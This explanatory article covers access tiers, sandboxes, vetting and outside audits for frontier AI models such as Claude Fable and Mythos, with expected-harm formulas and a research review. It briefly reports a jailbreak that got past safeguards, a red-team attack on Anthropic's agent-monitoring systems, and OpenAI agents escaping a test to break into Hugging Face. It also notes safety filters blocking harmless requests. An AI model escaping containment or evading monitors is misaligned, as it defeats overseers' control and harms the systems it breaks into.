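# Sandboxed and academic access to frontier AI models, and how access tiers change risk

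## What access tiers, sandboxes and outside audits are

An access tier is a class of users who get a given version of an AI model under given conditions. Developers of the most capable models now sort their users into tiers because the same ability can be used to help or to harm. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software is as useful to someone who wants to break in as to someone repairing the flaw. A developer may therefore offer the public a restricted version, give vetted professionals a less restricted one, and let academics or outside auditors see things that no customer sees.

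On 9 November 2026, the US developer Anthropic released the same underlying model in two access tiers, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want the model for security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

### Weights, hosting and safeguards

A model's abilities come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve its answers. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, train it further and remove behaviors the developer trained into it. Some developers publish their models' weights. Fable and Mythos are closed-weight models, so users send text to servers that hold the weights and get text back, through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). Researchers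 call this structured access, which means that people use a model through an interface the developer controls, without having a copy of the model.

A developer that hosts its model can withdraw, patch and restore it, which nobody can do once the weights are on other people's computers. Anthropic changed access to its models several times in 2026. In April it gave an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations. The company then considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Less than three months later, on 9 June, it put Fable 5 on general sale. Then someone found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026)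 reported on 1 July that both models had returned, with a new filter that blocks the jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

Safeguards limit harmful use. Developers train a model to refuse some requests, run filters (often called classifiers) on its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for misuse. When a filter flags a request to Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the user usually gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. The company says it does this because people could use the model for wide-reaching cyberattacks or to build dangerous bioweapons.

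In its June launch statement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it had tuned its safety filters conservatively and that they would sometimes stop harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average is a poor guide for a biologist, whose every session may touch a guarded subject. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce such false alarms, while still barring work in areas like virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

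Mythos is a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some refusals or filters removed. It seems to differ only slightly from Fable outside the guarded subjects. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. On its two cybersecurity benchmarks, the company reports scores for Mythos but not for Fable.

How much risk the safeguards prevent depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools they could get. If an attacker could get just as far with a search engine and a weaker model, restricting access to the stronger model achieves little.

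### What a tier fixes

An access tier sets who can use a model, what they can do with it, on what conditions, and for how long. Any paying user can use Fable 5.2 for everything except the guarded subjects for as long as Anthropic sells it, on the condition that their data is retained for 30 days. Applicants who want Mythos for security work go through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers of its own since October 2026.

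| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Attacking systems with the owner's permission, writing code that exploits flaws | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
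| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

All three include Mythos 5.2. In its launch statement Anthropic invited organisations to apply, but the programme's rules also allow individuals at the lowest tier, such as freelance researchers or volunteers who maintain free software. Any estimate of the risk depends on what "vetted users" means, because the term can cover 25 named specialists whom a government has helped to check, or an open-ended number of people who each showed a passport and described their work.

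Access tiers differ in breadth, which is how many people a tier admits, and depth, which is what each of them can do with the model or see of it. Specialized Access is narrow and deep. Access through a product can be broad and shallow. In August 2026, Anthropic built Mythos 5 into its own security product, Claude Security, and announced that partners' tools would follow (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Under the current programme rules, customers of an outside firm's approved product may benefit from the model's work, but they may not direct the model or see its raw output.

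The conditions of access include vetting, which means checking a user's identity, institution and purpose before granting access. An individual who applies to Anthropic needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe the security work they intend to do, and an in-house red team (staff who attack their own employer's systems to test them) must confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. After approval, Anthropic keeps users' data to monitor for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. It also sets security rules for users. Red Team Access, for instance, calls for background checks, company-controlled devices and logins that resist phishing.

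Some uses, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, stay forbidden however thoroughly a user has been vetted. Approval in one field also does not carry over to another, so the same biology filters apply to a penetration tester with the highest security clearance in the programme as to everyone else.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The terms also change, so a finding about a tier applies only to the month in which it was made. From 15 December 2026, for example, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived API keys, the strings of characters that software uses to log in.

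### Seeing the outputs and seeing the inside

Mythos users get fewer refusals, but they do not get access to the model's internals. Security researchers and auditors label levels of that access by colour. With black-box access, a person can only send requests and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access gives full access to the weights and internals, including the ability to train the model further.

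The borders are not quite settled. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count a tester who can read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, as sometimes still on black-box access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put the same material under grey-box. An announcement that testers had "grey-box access" may thus describe quite different arrangements, and it is safer to ask what exactly they could see. (Charnock and colleagues also propose a three-level scale that combines model access with information and time.)

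Removing safeguards and revealing internals are separate decisions. A tester can have a "helpful-only" model, one without refusals, but see only its outputs. Charnock and colleagues list this as a form of black-box testing. Testing this model lets the tester estimate what it could do for an attacker who had beaten the safeguards. With access to the internals, the tester can answer other questions, such as whether the model has a dangerous ability that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out.

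A developer can let researchers run some white-box analyses without handing over the model's weights, by providing a special interface and keeping the files on its own servers. This makes theft less likely, but information about the model can still leak. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who see output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

### Two kinds of sandbox

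The word "sandbox" causes confusion because people use it both for an environment that contains a model and for one that limits what a researcher can do.

In computing, a sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching outside systems. AI models need one because many now work as agents, running commands, writing files and opening network connections to complete a task. To test whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, a developer can build an imitation network on isolated machines and have the model attack it. The sandbox works if the attack stays inside, which depends on mundane details such as whether someone left an internet connection open.

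"Sandbox" can also mean a controlled workspace where people study sensitive material. Brundage and colleagues call these "clean rooms" and define them as physically or logically isolated environments for analysing sensitive information with less risk of exposure. A visiting researcher might use the developer's laptop in the developer's office, with no way to copy files out. Charnock and colleagues mention document rooms, escorts and personnel screening, which are all routine in other industries.

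A sandbox protects the outside world from what the model does, such as attacking a stranger's server, while a clean room protects the developer's secrets, such as technical details a visiting researcher might memorise. Neither replaces the other, so someone who tests an unreleased model's hacking skills on the developer's premises needs both. A "regulatory sandbox" is a different kind of scheme, in which a regulator lets firms try out new products under supervision and relaxed rules.

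### What academics want access for

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) treat access as necessary for AI governance because it makes outside research possible and helps spread the technology's benefits. They also warn that broad access to some systems may conflict with keeping them secure. The severity of this conflict depends a good deal on what the academic is trying to do.

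Most academics want the model as a research tool. A chemist or a historian needs a capable model, enough computing time and few unnecessary refusals, but not the weights. The main risk of giving them access is misuse, either by the researcher or by someone who gets into the researcher's account. In a 2026 announcement for scientists, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted seats for a year. Applicants had to be principal investigators (heads of research groups) or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution, and could then add members of their lab. The offer did not relax the filters, and Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to its weaker Opus models for professional work in their own fields. It said it was setting up a separate programme with the US government to let life scientists use Mythos. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, likewise offers selected institutions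 a less restricted version through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

Other academics study the model itself. They may want to know why it refuses, whether its stated reasoning matches its internal processing, or how easily further training undoes its safeguards. This work can require grey-box or white-box access and a fixed model version, because nobody can repeat the experiment if the developer replaces the model halfway through. Such research shifts the risks from harmful answers towards leaked designs, stolen weights and published methods for defeating filters. A university can apply to the Cyber Verification Program as an organisation, but this would not help these researchers much because the program loosens cyber filters for security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic lists the evidence it expects from in-house teams, testing firms and government teams, but has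 no separate category for university laboratories.

An academic may also audit the model on behalf of people who cannot check it themselves. A third-party audit is an assessment of a model or its developer's safety practices by an outside body. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" more strictly. The auditor must verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Besides information about the model, this includes records of how the company used its computing power, minutes of board meetings, and interviews with staff, because a company with a well-behaved model can still fail to notice a break-in. Some auditors are embedded assessors, who work inside the developer with access to some of its internal resources.

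Auditors, like other outsiders with access, can leak secrets, and those who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The risk specific to auditors is a wrong verdict that other people trust, so independence matters more for them than for a chemist using the model. For example, Anthropic's program for scientists includes credits worth up to $50,000 per project. The credits are harmless for protein research, but if a recipient later audits Anthropic, they are a financial relationship of the sort that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be required to disclose.

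### Where the risk goes

If a stranger asks Fable 5.2 for working attack code and the filters catch the request, the stranger gets at most a reply from Opus 4.8, without any extra help the stronger model would have given. But some of the risk moves to the approved users of Mythos, whose accounts have become worth stealing and whose honesty Anthropic has judged from documents. Tiers also create new problems. Legitimate researchers lose time to false alarms or give up their privacy to avoid them, and the developer alone decides who counts as legitimate. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders also learn less from testing the public product when only certain customers get the version with fewer guardrails. Whether tiers make the world safer on balance depends on which risks they remove, move and create, and how large each is.

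## The theory of how access limits lower or raise risk

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued for limits when the main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, a far weaker model than today's. He starts from the fact that a model's weights are both information that people can copy and pass on and a tool that they can use. A developer that shares the information cannot control what others do with it, because there is no "sweet spot" where a user knows enough to do only good. Researchers at Microsoft ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. This left the model unusable for anyone who could not replace the code, but it did not limit what people could do with the model once they found a substitute online.

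Structured access lets people use a model without giving them the information needed to modify or copy it. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the model, as refusals, or into procedures such as vetting. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy. This second kind works best when the developer hosts the model.

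Shevlane did not set out how much access a given model should get. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a rule, which they call proportionate accessibility. Access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm rise, and it should depend on how safe the system has proved to be. In their notation X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download the model anonymously), and it has to stay under a ceiling B:

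X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The ceiling stays the same or falls as capability C, autonomy A or the stakes in the field of use D increase, and it stays the same or rises as demonstrated safety S increases. At some maximum capability it reaches zero, which means nobody should build or deploy such a system. A system goes into the strictest tier that any one measure indicates, so an AI school tutor with frontier-level abilities counts as a frontier system. Toh and Jain want independent institutes, not developers, to set the tiers.

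The rule is that a developer should admit fewer people to each stronger model, but it doesn't specify how many. A developer that admits 25 specialists and another that admits 25,000 could both claim to follow it.

### How limits are meant to reduce harm

The most obvious benefit of access limits is that fewer people who would misuse a model can reach it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likens vetting to the know-your-customer checks that banks use to keep out money launderers. Identity checks also create a record of who used the model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) puts the cost of an online check at under $2 per user for subjects of moderate risk. The check would mainly deter misuse and help investigators after an incident, since a passport doesn't show what someone intends. A developer that knows who its users are can also enforce bans.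 As *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out, someone banned for trying jailbreaks has to get past the identity check again before the next attempt.

Access limits work best against amateurs. A thief who takes over a biologist's account appears in the logs as the biologist, and a ban does little to deter a foreign intelligence service.

Access limits can also give defenders time to prepare. Anton Leicht describes the usual sequence, in which the developer gives a dangerous model first to defenders, then to customers it reasonably trusts, and finally to everyone, perhaps only once the model is no longer the best available.

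How much the head start is worth depends on how fast each side moves. In the model that Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built, selected defenders get the AI at once but need a random time to put protection in place. Meanwhile attackers look for a substitute, by stealing the weights, say, or by using a foreign model. Let μ be the defenders' rate and λ the attackers' rate, so that the average waits are 1/μ and 1/λ years. If general release follows after τ years, the chance that protection is ready before both the release and the attackers' substitute is

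μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders need about five months on average and attackers a little over a year, so a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, the chance drops to 11%. Even an unlimited head start would barely help in that case, because the chance could never exceed one in nine (11.1%).

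*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) measured the effects of giving defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Compared with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from its models, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

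That is decent evidence that early access helps those who get it. But the share of flaws that were exploited fell only because the total number of flaws grew, while the number exploited did not change. The firms removed weaknesses that attackers might have found later, but there is no sign yet that attackers succeeded less often. Mosk also compares firms that had the model with firms that did not, so the result does not show whether a wider release would have gone better or worse.

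### What limits cost

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, argue that developers can give too much access or too little. They accept that sharing more about a model may make it easier to jailbreak. But limits that are too tight can prevent valuable uses, concentrate decisions among too few people and delay safety research. They suggest that if current models are low-risk and later ones are not, the present could be a critical period for that research. The assumption that current models are low-risk is weaker now than it was in 2024, but delay is still a concern because outside researchers need access to study the models.

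Access limits affect academics more than they once would have, because academics can rarely build a comparable model themselves. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that academic laboratories' share of large-scale models fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. The paper's proposed remedies include structured access and third-party audits, but these are also forms of limited access. In one arrangement that Shevlane suggests, a researcher uploads a tool for analysing the model's internals, and the developer runs it and sends back the results, but still chooses which tools to run.

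Limiting access to a few users also makes it harder for everyone else to judge the results. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) calls this "measurement opacity". If only a few firms can use a model that finds software flaws, the public cannot tell whether the model reduced total security work or shifted it to the software's maintainers.

Access limits can also shut out defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) favours giving defenders better access than attackers, but warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers obtain a capability elsewhere while most defenders still lack it. Schools, water utilities and hospitals are likely to lose out, because they attract attacks and have little money or expertise. The paper proposes giving access to those whose work protects others, such as the makers of operating systems and security products.

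Early access for defenders helps a hospital only if its suppliers are among those admitted. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) found no African organisation among those with access to Mythos. Mythos's developers expected equivalent models to spread within six to twelve months, after which attackers would not need approval to use them. African defenders would then face those attackers without having had early access to prepare.

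Mosk's data weaken this complaint a little. Independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws in companies' software, did not get Mythos Preview either. After the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many as before in other firms' code. Some of the benefit therefore reached firms outside the programme, because these researchers moved to software the model had not searched.

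In Commey's model, restriction gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than the excluded defenders do. Suppose instead that defenders find substitutes faster, so that after a year only 22% of them still lack one, compared with 82% of attackers. Publishing the AI model would then add almost four times as much capability for attackers as for defenders, which would be a good reason to withhold it.

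Substitutes for a restricted model can arrive quickly. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a UK government evaluation, published about three weeks after Glasswing's launch, in which a second developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos scored 68.6%. This weakens the argument that one company's restraint can hold back a capability. But a rival's model helps attackers only as far as the rival's safeguards allow, so the result doesn't show that attackers had the capability three weeks later.

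Supporters of limits can also argue that they stop most ordinary attackers. In the same work, a model found all nine bugs when it ran inside a set-up that experts had refined for months, but none when it worked autonomously. Few criminals could build such a set-up, so withholding a model that doesn't need one still holds most of them back. Critics can reply that rules based only on the model don't account for what skilled people can do with a weaker one. Both points seem right to the extent that the first concerns ordinary attackers and the second concerns skilled ones.

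Vetting may also inspire more confidence than it deserves. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a study of what personnel security can teach about AI, classes vetting as a "pre-trust" measure, meaning one applied before an organisation decides to trust someone. People change afterwards, and adversaries adapt to the checks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) acknowledges that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from insiders, and foreign agents are especially hard to catch. That judgement concerns a developer's own staff, whom it knows much better than a customer who applied through a form. Supporters respond that developers should keep watching users after admitting them, which makes monitoring and revocation at least as important as the initial check.

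### Who gets to decide

An early objection to access limits was that they concentrate power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that anyone with the full version of a powerful model has far more power than someone who can use it only through a restricted service, and that very few people would have the full version. Glasswing is a concrete example. A 2026 forum post, *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, grants that Anthropic seems to be behaving responsibly, but notes that one private company now decides by its own criteria which infrastructure deserves protection. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects to a handful of companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with them.

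Shevlane anticipated the objection and gave two replies. First, governments can set the rules for access, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, so the developer need not have final authority. Second, he doubts that distributing a technology also distributes power. People who can download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say over how anyone else uses it. Those who already have power may gain the most. If handcuffs became widely available, the police would still be the ones making arrests, and an employee cannot ask to use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss.

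The second reply is a good answer to the idea that openness makes people equal, but it does less to justify the developer's own power. That justification depends on the outside rules that the first reply calls for, and those rules can also concentrate power. The US government's export controls of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic found them so complex to comply with that it withdrew both models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) treats the episode as a warning that safety controls can also be used as political leverage over companies and foreign countries. It recommends spending on faster patching and stronger infrastructure, because open models may match Mythos within a year. It also concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

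*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) tries to define where a developer's authority should end. It argues that developers have a strong claim to decide whether to release a model and who may use its most dangerous functions, because they may see signs of dangerous capability that no customer could observe in time. They have a much weaker claim to decide which ordinary actions a customer's business may approve. This boundary would stop developers from interfering in their customers' affairs, but it does not address the Glasswing complaint, which is about who gets access in the first place. Toh and Jain also admit that access limits concentrate capability, though they think wide access to mid-level systems and structured access for auditors would reduce that concentration without eliminating it.

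### A simple model of expected harm

Analysts often break misuse risk into factors they can estimate separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply attempts, success and harm, then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for access through a public interface, less than 1 for gated access, and possibly more than 1 for published weights. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) compares an estimate of expected harm with a fixed threshold to judge whether safeguards are good enough.

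For comparing access tiers, a simpler formula will do:

expected harm = (users × share who misuse × harm per misuse × chance it is not stopped) + (chance of a leak or sandbox failure × harm from it)

Harm per misuse should include only the extra harm that the model makes possible, and measuring that extra harm requires uplift experiments. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units of harm per year, and cover only the misuse part of the formula.

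| Group | Users | Share who misuse | Harm per misuse | Chance not stopped | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics, with safeguards | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Specialists, without safeguards | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Auditors, on the specialists' terms | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 50% | 0.1 |
| Public, with safeguards | 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 5% | 500 |

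The number of people in a tier is a poor guide to its risk. There are 500 times as many academics as specialists, but the specialists are twice as risky as a group because each of them carries 1,000 times as much expected harm. The specialists are assumed to have a higher misuse rate, despite being vetted, because the rate covers stolen accounts as well as dishonest people, and an account without safeguards is a more attractive target for theft. If stricter vetting and account security cut their misuse rate to 1 in 10,000, the specialists' expected harm would fall to 0.1, well below the academics'.

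Now suppose the developer invites the 20 auditors to test the model in a sandbox. Misuse by auditors adds 0.1 to expected harm. If the sandbox has a 1% chance of failing and a failure would cause harm of 50, that adds another 0.5, for a total of 0.6. The auditors also find holes in the safeguards, and the developer's repairs cut the academics' unstopped share from 5% to 1%, which lowers their expected harm from 0.5 to 0.1. On these numbers, the audit does more harm than good, because it adds 0.6 and prevents only 0.4.

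If the same repairs protect 100 million members of the public, expected harm falls from 500 to 100, and the 0.6 added by the audit is tiny by comparison. The audit breaks even at 150,000 users. This favours deep audits of models that many people will use, even if the audit itself is risky. Money for making audits safer would probably do the most good if spent on the sandbox, since five sixths of the audit's expected harm came from there and the rest from the auditors. Cutting the chance of sandbox failure to below 0.6% would make the audit worthwhile for the academics alone.

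### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is failures that defeat several protections at once. Suppose the academics' 5% comes from two layers, a filter that misses 25% of misuse and account monitoring that misses 20%. These rates multiply to 5%, but that is the unstopped share only if the misses are unrelated. If the same disguise works against both layers, all the misuse that monitoring misses may also get past the filter. The unstopped share is then 20%, and the academics' expected harm is 2.0, twice the specialists'. This reverses the ranking of the tiers, even though each layer performs as well as it did in testing.

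Assuming that safeguards fail independently can make a stack of them look almost perfect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which several protections together fail one time in ten billion if their failures are independent. That condition is doubtful for access tiers, which can share an underlying model, a login system and a developer's servers, so one break-in could expose all of them. It could also make auditors' accounts and the sandbox fail together, which a calculation that assumes independence would treat as separate events.

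Engineers of large physical machines face a similar problem. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) gives common-cause failures as one reason that safety at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, can't be reduced to a set of independent limits. In 2008 an electrical fault there released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, at a flow well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. The figure of 50 units of harm from a sandbox failure could also be much too low.

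An average also doesn't show when the harm arrives. A 5% chance that misuse goes unstopped could mean that one attempt in 20 succeeds every year, or that the filters fail completely in one year out of 20. The expected harm to the public is 500 units a year either way. But in the second case, 10,000 units arrive in a single year, which could overwhelm hospitals or security teams that would have coped with 500 a year. Commey allows for this by penalizing a large gap between attackers and defenders disproportionately more than a small one.

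The formula also uses fixed numbers, but real attackers respond to what developers do. Removing safeguards from a tier makes its accounts more valuable, so thieves will probably take over a larger share of them, and each stolen account can be used to do more harm. As rival models catch up, misusing the restricted model adds less harm. A restriction can then lose most of its protective value while still burdening researchers and excluded defenders.

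The formula leaves out benefits, so it gives a perfect score to a model that nobody uses. A fuller version would subtract the attacks that defenders prevent and the value of users' research. Commey includes such benefits when comparing four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanent controlled access came out best in 18% of them, and a head start for defenders followed by general release in 31%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. Narrower or wider ranges moved the figure for controlled access between 8% and 32%. The formula also omits abuse of power by whoever controls access, because it counts only misuse by users, leaks and sandbox failures.

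## What researchers and expert panels say about access and its dangers

The formula for expected harm uses figures that are hard to get, such as how often thieves take over an auditor's account. Developers disclose few such incidents, so several studies rely instead on answers from scientists who study AI models, evaluators who test them, and security specialists. Their answers are good evidence of what access people need for their work, but weaker evidence of how dangerous that access is, because probably few of them have seen it go wrong.

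### What researchers asked for in 2023

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to find the least access that outsiders need for useful safety research. They interviewed 12 researchers, nearly all for about half an hour. Six worked at universities, four at AI companies, and two were academics on sabbatical at companies. Half of the 12 studied alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), four worked on evaluation, and two worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

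They also reviewed 66 safety papers and recorded how each team accessed the model it studied. Company researchers used models built by their own organisation in 26 of 37 papers. Academics did so in one of 18, and mostly relied on models whose weights anyone could download. The sample probably overstates industry's share of safety research, because the search started with publications from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. Even so, none of the 44 papers on alignment or interpretability relied on an API alone, compared with five of the 15 on evaluation.

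Seven interviewees, all based at universities, said that access often decided which projects they took on. One wanted to study how further training changes a model's behavior, which was impossible without a practical way to train the model. Seven of the 12 interviewees brought up abilities that appeared only in the largest models. For example, GPT-4 could keep track of a conversation in which "X" stood for sunflowers, but the best downloadable models of the time struggled, so they were of little use for studying how models do this. The example is dated, but the same problem arises whenever the newest closed models can do something that downloadable ones can't.

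Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the models they were studying. This lack of information has misled at least one author, who attributed a model's odd behavior to training on human feedback and learned after publication that the model had never had such training.

Evaluators were more content, and several said they could do a lot of useful work by sending prompts and reading the answers, provided they could afford enough prompts. Interpretability researchers wanted access to nearly everything, but agreed their methods were at an early stage. Bucknall and Trager therefore left access to internals out of their recommendations and proposed a "research API" with five features. They also recorded what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered to ordinary API users in August 2023.

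| Request | Purpose | On offer in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about size, training and data | Explaining results as well as reporting them | Nothing |
| Output probabilities and control over how the model picks words | Seeing the full range of its behavior | Probabilities of the five likeliest next words from OpenAI; basic settings from all three |
| Old versions that stay available | Repeating experiments | Not catalogued |
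| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Bringing out hidden abilities | Older GPT-3 models only, from OpenAI |
| Families of models that differ in one respect, such as size | Finding out what causes an ability | OpenAI and Anthropic |

Bucknall and Trager wanted developers to offer these features in tiers, with the most sensitive reserved for the researchers they trusted most. A board independent of the developer's research could weigh each proposed project's benefits and drawbacks and decide whether to grant access. They acknowledged that someone would first have to define what counts as research and decide who belongs in which tier.

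Twelve interviews can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. The five requests also reflect what the interviewees wanted, and a developer that has to pay for and secure the access might rank them quite differently.

### What developers have provided since

Some items on the list have since become easier to get. Charnock and colleagues noted in January 2026 that customers could fine-tune GPT-4o, a much later model than GPT-3, through Microsoft's cloud service. Some outside evaluators had seen a model's chain of thought. OpenAI and Anthropic had also let UK and US government testers examine several versions of their safety filters, along with design details and known weaknesses. But no outside evaluator appeared to have tested a closed model with white-box access.

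Brundage and colleagues gave a gloomier account in the same month, writing that evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data, chains of thought, model internals or even basic documentation of how the developer trained the model. Both accounts could be right if the first describes the best cases and the second describes the usual ones. Independent researchers seem to have less access than evaluators. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists four things that only the companies hold: usage logs, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data, and internal test results.

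The largest change came later in 2026, when developers began to let auditors work inside their companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI after the company's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

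The OpenAI visit had narrow terms. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), three researchers worked on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded assessors, and OpenAI's chief executive spoke of giving them employee-like access.

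Embedded assessment goes well beyond what the 2023 interviewees asked for, but it does little to help a university laboratory that wants output probabilities and a model version that does not change. None of these steps provides the research API that Bucknall and Trager proposed.

### Three levels of access

A label such as "grey-box access" doesn't tell readers enough about an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025), which drew on interviews mostly with third-party evaluators, proposes that every published evaluation should state who did it, how much time and computing power they had, and any conflicts of interest. (It had to leave out two interviewees who had spoken off the record, because it could not confirm in time what it might attribute to them. Studies of this kind may miss some of what evaluators would say only in private.)

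In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues propose a scale for such statements. The paper draws on public evaluation reports, existing standards, research literature and discussions with experts, but is not a survey. The scale separates three aspects of access.

The first is model access, which runs from black-box to white-box. Black-box testing can reveal dangerous abilities before release at little risk to the developer's secrets, but nobody can try every possible prompt, so the result depends on the tester's skill at drawing out the model's abilities. With grey-box access, testers can read output probabilities instead of estimating them from thousands of answers, and can fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. If their notes leak, attackers may learn ways around the safeguards. White-box access adds activations (the values the model computes while processing a prompt) and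 gradients (the signals training uses to adjust the weights). These can expose behavior that prompting misses, but they also make the model easier to reverse-engineer.

The second aspect is information about four subjects: training data, the model's deployment set-up, internal tests, and safety measures. The information on each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal tests, for instance, a developer might only confirm that outside evaluators' findings do not contradict its own, as OpenAI once did for METR. It could also describe its methods and sample sizes, or share full reports and transcripts. Full reports let evaluators catch mistakes and selective reporting, but may contain dangerous details, such as information about specific pathogens.

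The third is time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehavior, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. But longer evaluations occupy the developer's staff and can delay a release. The developer may also change the model in the meantime, and the evaluators then test a version that nobody will use.

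Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, with and without safeguards; chain of thought; versions from different stages of training | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Activations and gradients, direct testing of the filters |
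| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, how the filters work and perform | Deployment settings, detailed account of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports, filter thresholds |
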